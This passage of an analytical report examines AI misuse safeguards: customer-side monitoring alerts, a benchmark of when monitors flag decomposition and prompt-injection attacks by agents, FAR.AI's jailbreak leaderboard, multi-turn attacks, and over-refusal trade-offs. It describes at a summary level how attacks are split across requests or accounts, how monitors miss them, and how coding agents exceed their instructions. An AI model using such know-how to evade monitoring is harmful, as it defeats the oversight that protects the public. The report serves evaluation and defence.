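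Many businesses accepted Anthropic's reasons but still could not use the models. Sharing data with another company meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts, and some had rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to compromise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing for an expected stock-market listing. Ordinary users had less bargaining power, and when Anthropic announced the new arrangement, Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reported that the 30-day rule would remain for non-enterprise customers.

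### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers in public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer provides the cloud storage and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. "Zero retention" here means that the customer stores the conversations and Anthropic keeps no copy.

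Automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They also look for agents that go beyond what their users intended. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its environment. Help Net Security reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the conversations.

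When the system finds a worrying pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case". These alerts are like tickets in a security team's queue, and are not safety cases in the usual sense of arguments about a deployment's risk. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, says an alert contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The alert contains no prompts or answers.

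The customer's security team then has seven days to review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. But Exame reports that staff cannot directly read the protected records in their own storage. If so, a team may need separate logs of the conversations to investigate an alert properly.

The arrangement does not cover some uses of Claude, including uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Customers who need strict privacy have to check each of these separately. The news site The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026.

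### When customers review their own alerts

If a bank's key is stolen, the new arrangement may work better than the old one. The bank's security staff know who should be using Claude, and for what, so they may recognise an intruder faster than Anthropic could. They also have strong reasons to act, because the intruder is spending the bank's money and may be reading its data.

The incentives are much worse when the customer or its paying users are responsible for the misuse. The developer of the covert biology platform treated Claude's blocks as a fault to fix for its clients. If such a company received alerts about its own users, it would learn which activity to disguise. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should keep many such companies out if it checks them well. Anthropic receives metadata from the monitoring but not the conversations, so it can't easily tell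 whether a customer's explanation of an alert is true.

Keeping each customer's data separate may also make some campaigns harder to detect. The hacktivist rotated among stolen keys and blended into their owners' traffic. If an attacker spread 100 requests evenly over keys from ten companies, each company's storage would hold only ten of them, as in the earlier example with ten accounts. Anthropic might be able to connect some of these requests through the metadata, but it does not explain in its announcement how the system handles attacks across customers or how long the rolling window is. The window's length matters just as much, because an attacker willing to wait could spread requests over a longer period.

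The new system also limits what human investigators can do. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002 across accounts. If an operation were hidden in traffic covered by the new system, Anthropic's staff could not read the transcripts and would need help from every affected customer. A customer who took the full seven days to answer an alert would be too late to stop a three-hour break-in, but could still help shorten a campaign lasting weeks.

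The transition created another gap. From 1 September, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. For up to 12 weeks before the beta, those customers could use the models under an arrangement Anthropic considered insufficient against misuse spread over many sessions. The risk was probably modest for large, well-known firms, but credentials stolen from them would have been especially useful to an attacker during that time.

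Anthropic's announcement gives no recall or false positive rate for the new system. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* notes that the system's effectiveness will need to be assessed once it operates at a larger scale. If customers answer honestly, Anthropic can use their reports to estimate what share of its alerts are correct. To estimate recall, it could plant simulated campaigns in the traffic of customers who agree, and spread them over enough sessions, accounts and weeks to resemble the operations in its threat reports.

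## An Oxford benchmark of when monitors notice harm

Researchers can measure recall directly if they write the attacks themselves and mix them with harmless conversations. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) did this with about 6,200 AI agent transcripts in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They ran 17 monitor configurations on the transcripts and recorded whether each one flagged an attack and at which message. Timing matters because an agent can send stolen data in a single step, and a flag after that step can't bring the data back.

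The benchmark covers decomposition by the user and prompt injection through instructions planted in emails and other material. The user is usually a victim of prompt injection, but a company might want one monitor to catch both kinds of attack.

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues had built a sequential monitor for decomposition attacks. It rereads all the user's requests whenever a new one arrives, and stops the conversation when the estimated probability of a harmful goal passes a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team found that a small model with a good prompt worked better as the monitor than reasoning models did, at a fraction of the cost, and that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made attacks harder to recognise. But Chen's scoring gave full credit for flagging the first request, when the user might only have asked for public information.

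### Simulating the agent and its tools

Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from Chen's dataset. Each harmful task is a list of 3 to 13 requests. The dataset contains only the user's side of the conversation, so the researchers had Google's open model Gemma 4 play the agent. After each request, Gemma wrote the agent's next message, its tool calls and simulated results for those calls, without running any tools. The researchers also made a harder version of the 582 harmful transcripts by mixing in unrelated requests, as Chen's team had done.

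For injection, they started from recorded runs of AgentDojo, an existing test of whether agents obey planted instructions. They cut each run soon after the planted instruction reached the agent and had Gemma write the rest. In 1,881 transcripts, the agent obeys the instruction. In another 947, it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. These count as harmless even though they contain the same planted text.

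Simulation takes few resources and hurts nobody, but a monitor might respond to quirks in Gemma's writing instead of signs of misuse. Gemma also had access to the user's real goal while writing, and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked. To check whether this made the attacks easier to detect, Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without showing Gemma the goal. One of their monitors flagged 40 of the rewritten transcripts, compared with 42 of the originals. This suggests that the leaked goal made little difference to that monitor, though the transcripts could contain other clues.

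### The harm window

In the paper's running example, a user gets an agent to steal financial data from a company. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Starts looking up public information about the company | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email to trick employees into revealing passwords | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | Timely |
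| 41–51 | Collects the passwords and logs in as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Commits to sending the financial data to the attacker | Timely |
| 68 | Sends the data | Timely |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The harm window runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action (message 25) to the act that completes the goal (message 68). A flag at message 1 would rest on almost no evidence and interrupt many people with ordinary reasons to look up a company. The draft at message 14 also falls outside the window, because an unsent email harms nobody. A flag at message 68 still counts because the monitor reads each action before the agent carries it out, but by message 71 the data has gone.

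The window for a timely alarm stays open until the attacker reaches the final goal, which can be long after the first damage. A monitor that first raised an alarm at message 67 would get full credit, although the agent had already stolen passwords and broken into an employee's account.

Pramod and colleagues use the window to split recall into three parts:

recall = early + timely + late.

The parts are the shares of harmful transcripts whose first flag falls before, inside and after the window. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that flags the draft at message 14 and the decision to send it at message 25 gets no credit for timing.

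For decomposition, Claude Opus 5 labeled where each window starts. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 transcripts, which the researchers left out of the timing results. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labeled 40 of the transcripts and marked the same message as Claude in only 27. The median window is ten messages long, so a small difference in where it starts can change whether a flag counts. Injection windows have a much clearer start, the moment the agent acts on the planted instruction, and are at most three messages long.

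### Judging the action or the content

Fourteen of the 17 configurations are general-purpose language models with different prompts. Three give each message they judge a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The other eleven give a probability or a score out of 100, which the researchers converted to the same scale. The researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to summarise how well the scores separate harmful from harmless transcripts. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript has a higher top score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

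Suppose three harmful transcripts have top scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones have 6, 2 and 1. The harmful transcript scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on when the top score occurred. It also covers every threshold, including many that no company would use.

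A content-framed monitor rates how malicious the conversation is as a whole. An action-framed monitor rates what the agent is doing now. These are the main results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at the best thresholds that flag no more than 10% of harmless transcripts:

| What the monitor sees and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | Timely | Injection: AUC | Recall | Timely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
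| Current message, action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, content | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | no usable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation, action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out by a first model call, action | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The content-framed monitor's AUC of 0.52 on injection is barely better than chance. Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, and the monitor reacts to it whether or not the agent obeys. It gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%. Asking about the agent's action instead, with the same conversation in view, raised the AUC on injection to 0.985 and lowered it on decomposition by only 0.008. The improvement on injection appeared in all nine models tested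 with both prompts, so it is not specific to Gemma.

When a content-framed monitor flags a transcript in which the agent ignored a planted instruction, it has detected a real attack that failed, so the result doesn't show that such monitors miss injections. A security team may well want to hear about these failed attacks. But the monitor can't tell them from successful ones, which makes it a poor trigger for stopping an agent.

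On decomposition, in all nine models, monitors that saw the whole conversation scored 0.03 to 0.09 higher in AUC than those that saw only the current message. This agrees with Chen's earlier finding, although both studies used the same harmful requests.

The other three configurations use guard models, ready-made safety classifiers that developers can add to their products. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did well on decomposition without mixed-in requests, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90. Their AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.63 on injection, where they caught 49% and 24% of the attacks at the 10% limit. Guard models sort text into categories of harmful content, and neither model has a category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with a policy list written for the benchmark raised its AUC on decomposition to 0.93 but didn't help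 with injection.

The guard models' timing was more competitive on decomposition attacks. Llama Guard flagged 42% of attacks inside the window with its own categories and 46% with the benchmark's list, matching Gemma's action-framed monitor on the same transcripts. Qwen3Guard flagged 27%.

### Why most flags on decomposition come early

The best monitor flagged about half of the decomposition attacks inside the window, and even that figure is optimistic. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data, which a company could not do with future attacks. They also report what happens when they set the threshold beforehand, using a separate set of harmless transcripts:

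| What the monitor sees and judges | Early | Timely | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious quotes, action | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Current message, action | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole conversation, action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Whole conversation, content | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

The action-framed monitor that sees the whole conversation drops from 43% to 21%, below the one that sees only the current message. Its threshold was too low and flagged 13% of harmless transcripts, which partly explains the early flags. But it also did worse than the current-message monitor, at 26% against 33%, when Pramod and colleagues averaged over 500 random choices of the calibration set. Showing a monitor the whole conversation therefore clearly improves recall, but it is doubtful whether it improves timing.

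Hardly any flags are late. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason behind it. Most companies would want to stop an attack while the agent was still drafting the phishing email, so the low figures for timely flags make these monitors look worse than they are.

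The scoring rule penalizes the content-framed monitor most because this monitor often flags the user's request, one message before the agent commits to carrying it out. When the researchers allowed the monitor to flag only the agent's messages, its best timely figure rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action-framed monitor's 43%.

Early flags can wrongly catch harmless users, who sometimes take the same preparatory steps. For instance, a company's security staff may draft a fake phishing email to train their colleagues. The false positive rate should include these mistakes, but only if the harmless transcripts include such people. The benchmark's harmless tasks are ordinary multi-step jobs, so the false positive rate among security professionals is probably higher than the benchmark's.

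An earlier benchmark suggests that timing is easier when harm has an obvious beginning. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that go beyond their instructions without a malicious user. A flag earned credit only if it came between the first rogue step and three steps later. A monitor built from 847 text-matching rules detected 86% of the rogue runs, but its timing was no better than chance, largely because it flagged harmless code before the first rogue step. A language model caught 95% of the runs, and 89% of those detections came within the three-step limit. Pramod and colleagues' best monitor did similarly well on injection, where the agent also turns harmful at one clear point. In decomposition the harm builds up gradually, and even the models that labelled the transcripts often disagreed about where it began.

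### When the agent refuses

Another 1,644 transcripts copy a harmful one up to some point, after which the agent refuses. If it refuses at what would have been its first harmful commitment, Pramod and colleagues count any flag as a false alarm, because the agent never does anything harmful. With most of the models tested, action-framed monitors flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. With nearly all the models, content-framed monitors flagged 82–99% and typically gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10, probably because the refusals name the harmful purpose.

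Whether these flags are false alarms depends on what the monitor is for. A flag isn't needed to stop an agent that was about to refuse anyway, but it helps a team looking for accounts to investigate if it leads them to a user who has assembled half of a phishing campaign. Anthropic discovered the covert biology platform by following up on requests that its classifiers had already blocked.

### False alarms at the scale of a real product

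A limit of 10% false alarms would be far too loose for automatic blocking. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, a figure 200 times lower. The units differ, since one figure counts whole transcripts and the other single exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a transcript with seven exchanges would have a chance of

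1 − 0.9995⁷ ≈ 0.35%.

The gap is then still roughly 30-fold. The classifiers also cover a much narrower subject, so the comparison shows how strict a real product can be but doesn't establish which monitor is better.

A 10% limit on false positives better suits the first stage of a cascade, where a flag only triggers a second check. Anthropic's two-stage cascade passed about the same share of its traffic to the larger classifier. Blocking would require a much higher threshold, and most of these monitors don't have one. Pramod and colleagues tried three of their main monitors on both threats with Gemma. At a 2% limit, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold because too many harmless transcripts received the maximum score. On decomposition, Claude Haiku 4.5 could meet even the 10% limit only by flagging nothing scored below 10. It then raised no false alarms, but its recall was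 just 55%. The test also included fewer than 150 harmless transcripts, so the monitor's actual false positive rate could still be around 2%.

The benchmark is too small to test a monitor at the low false-alarm rates used in production. It has 525 harmless transcripts for measuring false alarms on decomposition, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.19%, nearly four times Anthropic's figure of 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.05%, researchers would need about 6,000 harmless transcripts with none flagged.

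Recall in real use is likely to be lower too. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results probably overstate safety, because no set of rules covers every harmful goal and real attackers can try attacks that a fixed dataset doesn't include. They ran a small adaptive test in which a model reworded transcripts that a monitor had already caught. With up to five tries per transcript, it got at most 5 of 40 past the monitor. Against the action-framed monitor at the 10% limit, it succeeded with none of 40 injections and one of 40 decompositions.

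The attacker in that test could change the wording but not what the agent did, which is a severe handicap against a monitor that judges actions. Pramod and colleagues contrast their result with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the attacks include the agent's actions. In that test, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with its false alarm rate limited to 1%, missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials. The adversary in SLEIGHT-Bench is the agent itself, so its success rate doesn't carry over directly to users, who can only steer an agent through their requests.

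## FAR.AI's public ranking of safeguards, and why a clean score is not enough

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on stored transcripts, whereas FAR.AI, the nonprofit that had earlier tested ChatGPT agent, attacked complete commercial systems through their developers' ordinary interfaces. It published the results as a ranking, the AI Security Leaderboard, on 29 July 2026. Developers mostly compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against every company's model.

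### How FAR.AI ran the test

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half state their harmful purpose openly.

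The attacks combine 67 techniques. The researchers adapted most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few themselves. The techniques can form more than 100 million attacks, and the researchers tried 1,500 of them. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500. All the attacks were static, including the follow-up messages in some of them.

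Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million queries for four models. The researchers therefore tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept only the attacks that worked on at least half. They tried those on 24 new requests, again kept the ones that worked on at least half, and tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain (54 of 72), even if it failed in the other four.

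Language models graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it complied, addressed the request, and contained at least half of the harmful details in a rubric. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automatic graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search | Technical requests answered with no jailbreak, out of 180 |
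|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | 0 |

That makes 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column shows how often a model complied when researchers simply asked the same question up to ten times. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

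The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 figure is instead a statistical lower bound on what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak by the same kind of search, if one exists. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" is true when comparing Grok 4.5 with the two strongest models, but the gap between Gemini and those models is about fiftyfold. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who screens attacks in small batches and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This method narrows both gaps, with a typical cost per domain of $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini.

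The results by domain are more informative than the ranking. For each domain, the table shows how often the company's system blocked requests that used no jailbreak before they reached the model, alongside the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked first | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked first | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
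| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Grok and Gemini blocked most requests before the model answered only in biology, which was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for either. This suggests that separate filters help a lot. Other protections can also be effective, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests this way and still resisted every attack. Claude Fable 5 blocked every request before the model answered in all five domains.

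Grading errors could also explain the biology result, because the graders missed a third of the real successes in that domain. If they missed answers at random at that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would get credit for about 48, six short of the cut-off, and would qualify as universal only about 8% of the time. The graders probably miss fewer of the answers that strong attacks produce, since expert-guided attacks did qualify ten times in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of successes.

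FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack costing $58 to develop extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The paper does not support this, because neither the random nor the expert-guided attacks included a universal biology jailbreak for that model.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. FAR.AI did not measure severity. But nearly half of the expert-guided attacks worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one domain, so Gemini's failures went beyond a few odd answers. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

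Another ranking that summer, by the security company F5, had much the same result at the extremes, with Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5 Labs, *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, 2026). A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places the newer Grok 4.7 third. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards a lot between versions, or Grok 4.7 may do well only on F5's particular attacks.

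### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose that a randomly assembled attack has probability p of being a universal jailbreak for a certain model. The chance that 1,000 such attacks all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks assembled this way would work. That sounds tiny, but 0.3% of 100 million possible attacks is 300,000.

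An attacker needs only one attack that works. If one random attack in 1,000 worked, FAR.AI would have had a 37% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who could make 5,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked, unless the company banned them first.

The 0.3% limit also applies only to attacks assembled in the same random way, and experienced attackers can succeed much more often. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. The expert's attacks all failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is reassuring, but the expert did not tailor them to any particular model and had to spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies. A real attacker could target one model, focus on the most promising strategies, and use techniques outside FAR.AI's set.

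Other testers' experience suggests that undiscovered universal jailbreaks are common. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, summarising the institute's work in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), reported that every frontier system remained vulnerable, although defences had improved. Over six months, the time needed to break some systems rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Given that record, a new model is likely to have a universal jailbreak too, and 1,500 failed static attacks make that only slightly less likely.

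GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. Five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the leaderboard paper, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness that his own test had missed. The article gives no success rate, and the jailbreak might not meet FAR.AI's 75% cut-off. Even so, it is a serious failure in a domain where the leaderboard shows none.

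Before FAR.AI's test, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, according to *GPT-5.6*, its system card for the model family. At an assumed $1 per hour, that is roughly 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200 bound. A model that has been through such a search can be expected to resist combinations of public techniques, so passing FAR.AI's test adds little information about how well it would resist a new technique.

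The previous model, GPT-5.5, has a similar history. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI, which found nothing, may have tested a stronger version.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

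FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers because they would have cost too much to run across so many requests. Research by Cisco, which sells networking and security products, gives some idea of how much this omission matters. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models on about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker kept trying.

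The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from a low single-digit percentage with single prompts to nearly 25% with multi-turn attacks. It rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models, which had refused single prompts most reliably. The order of the models also changed, so a static ranking can mislead a buyer even about which model is safest.

The comparison measures more than adaptation. An attacker who can adapt can always start with the best fixed prompt, so they should never do worse than one limited to fixed prompts. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models did better against the multi-turn attacks, and one had the lowest failure rate of any model, about 8%. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in the requests or the quality of the attacks. Cisco's figures show that the choice of test matters, but we can't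 use them to estimate how much FAR.AI's numbers would rise if its attackers adapted.

Cisco also found that turning on reasoning cut one Grok model's failure rate against multi-turn attacks by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so customers who choose a lower setting may have weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

Even a model that breaks rarely on each attempt can be easy to break with patience. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in late 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of a break per attempt on chemical-weapons requests. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts would be

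1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 1 − 0.943⁵⁰ ≈ 95% for Gemini 4 Neon.

An attacker will do worse than this by repeating a failed idea and better by learning from each refusal. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests.

Developers can also train against static tests. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method to generate millions of attacks as data for building safeguards. This would be worth doing, because it would close off techniques that anyone can find online. But a model trained on those attacks could pass the test without becoming much better at resisting anything else, so its score would no longer be good evidence of how well it resists new attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this. Secrecy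 slows the problem but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### What a refusal score leaves out

FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much uplift they gave. The red teamers who labelled the 600 answers were not subject specialists and judged only whether an answer was concrete enough for a specialist to assess. A confident recipe that would not work could therefore count as a success.

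The score is good evidence about whether safeguards hold, but it can't show uplift over what is freely available. The researchers built the rubrics from jailbroken answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), so a tested model succeeds by supplying details that DeepSeek-V4-Pro already supplies. Timm and colleagues argue that jailbroken answers are becoming nearly as good as normal ones, and the study of Anthropic's biology classifier that found a capability loss of under 5% supports them. A capable model's jailbroken answers are therefore more likely to be useful, but someone still has to measure how useful.

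FAR.AI also sent no harmless requests, so a system that refused every message would have tied for first place. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 360 harmful requests before the model answered, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how many legitimate requests they would also have blocked, such as those from chemistry students and network engineers. Some of Fable 5's strength may come from the wide safety margin Anthropic chose.

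Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, designed the benchmark *Fortress* to expose this trade-off. It contains more than 1,000 harmful prompts written by human red teamers, 500 of them public, covering weapons, political violence and crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For instance, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of that crime.

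Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains usable information. Three language models vote on these questions, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. A second score gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Results for some models from 2024 and 2025 show how the two scores can diverge:

| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
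|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 tie for first place for risk, because the difference between them is within the margin of error. A ranking like FAR.AI's would score the two equally, even though Claude refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as o3.

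The pairs in FORTRESS are probably too easy to show how much blocking harms legitimate users. A model that answers history questions but refuses questions about virus cultures or software flaws harms few legitimate users other than the virologists and security engineers who need those answers. FORTRESS also consists of single fixed prompts, so it shares the other weaknesses of static tests. Its pairing is still a clear improvement, and FAR.AI could add harmless counterparts to its own requests with little effort.

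### Why a floor is still useful

FAR.AI agrees that a clean result does not certify a model as secure. Along with the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack from the set reliably extracts usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that several developers already run defences that stop these attacks and have described them publicly, so a company whose model fails has not done what its competitors have shown to be possible.

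The case for such a floor rests on an asymmetry between passing and failing. Suppose that 20% of models have adequate safeguards and that all of these pass, while 40% of the inadequate ones pass too (all three numbers are invented). After a pass, the probability that a model's safeguards are adequate is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 38%.

If a model fails the test, the probability that its safeguards are adequate falls to zero, at least if the model is capable enough to do damage. Passing nearly doubles the probability from its value before the test, but the safeguards are still more likely to be inadequate than adequate. A government could sensibly refuse to buy models that fail, and spend its limited budget for expert testing on those that pass.

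There is also good reason to think companies can fix what the test finds. Davies reports that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks, and attributes the gains in safety to engineering effort. But a newer version is not necessarily safer. Grok 4.3 had ten universal biology jailbreaks and Grok 4.5 had none, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

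Whether failures lead to repairs depends on the developer. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, puts a fix in place and tests again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the maker of Grok a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Two companies with the same score can therefore leave attackers very different amounts of time to use the jailbreaks they find, a difference that testing the models at a single point in time cannot measure.

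### Attackers can choose the weakest model

The launch post argues that everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest capable models within reach, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. There is evidence that attackers do try more than one model. Zhipu's employees switched to other American models when Fable 5's safeguards hindered them. University of Cambridge researchers found evidence that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used models from six companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the group trains its members in jailbreaking.

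A model's good score may not reduce the overall risk if attackers can use a less protected model instead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Model A would add 10 percentage points to a weapons project's chance of success, and its safeguards fail 1% of the time. Model B would add 8 points, and its safeguards fail 80% of the time. The attacker's expected gain is 0.1 points from A and 6.4 from B, so the attacker chooses B. Making A's safeguards ten times stronger would not change that, but making B's as strong as A's current ones would reduce the attacker's best expected gain to 0.1 points.

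A's safeguards still help in the meantime. Without them, the attacker would choose A and gain 10 points, so the safeguards prevent the last 3.6 of those points. Safeguards on a leading model matter most when that model can do things that no poorly protected model can. This is why Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models mattered in the suspension dispute.

FAR.AI ranked only closed models, which run on their developers' computers. The easiest model to misuse is more likely to be an open-weight one, because anyone who downloads it can run it without input filters, output filters or account checks, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Davies said open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In an earlier Cisco study described by Help Net Security, multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against one of eight open-weight models. These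 figures understate the problem because they measure how well a model's refusals withstand attack, and anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the refusals.

No minimum standard for hosted models can fix this. If model B in the example were open-weight, a determined attacker could bypass its safeguards every time and gain 8 points from it, so A's safeguards could prevent only the remaining 2. F5 Labs found that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security. If that continues, strong safeguards on a closed model will protect only until an open-weight model can do the same things, and how long that takes will matter as much as the safeguards' score.

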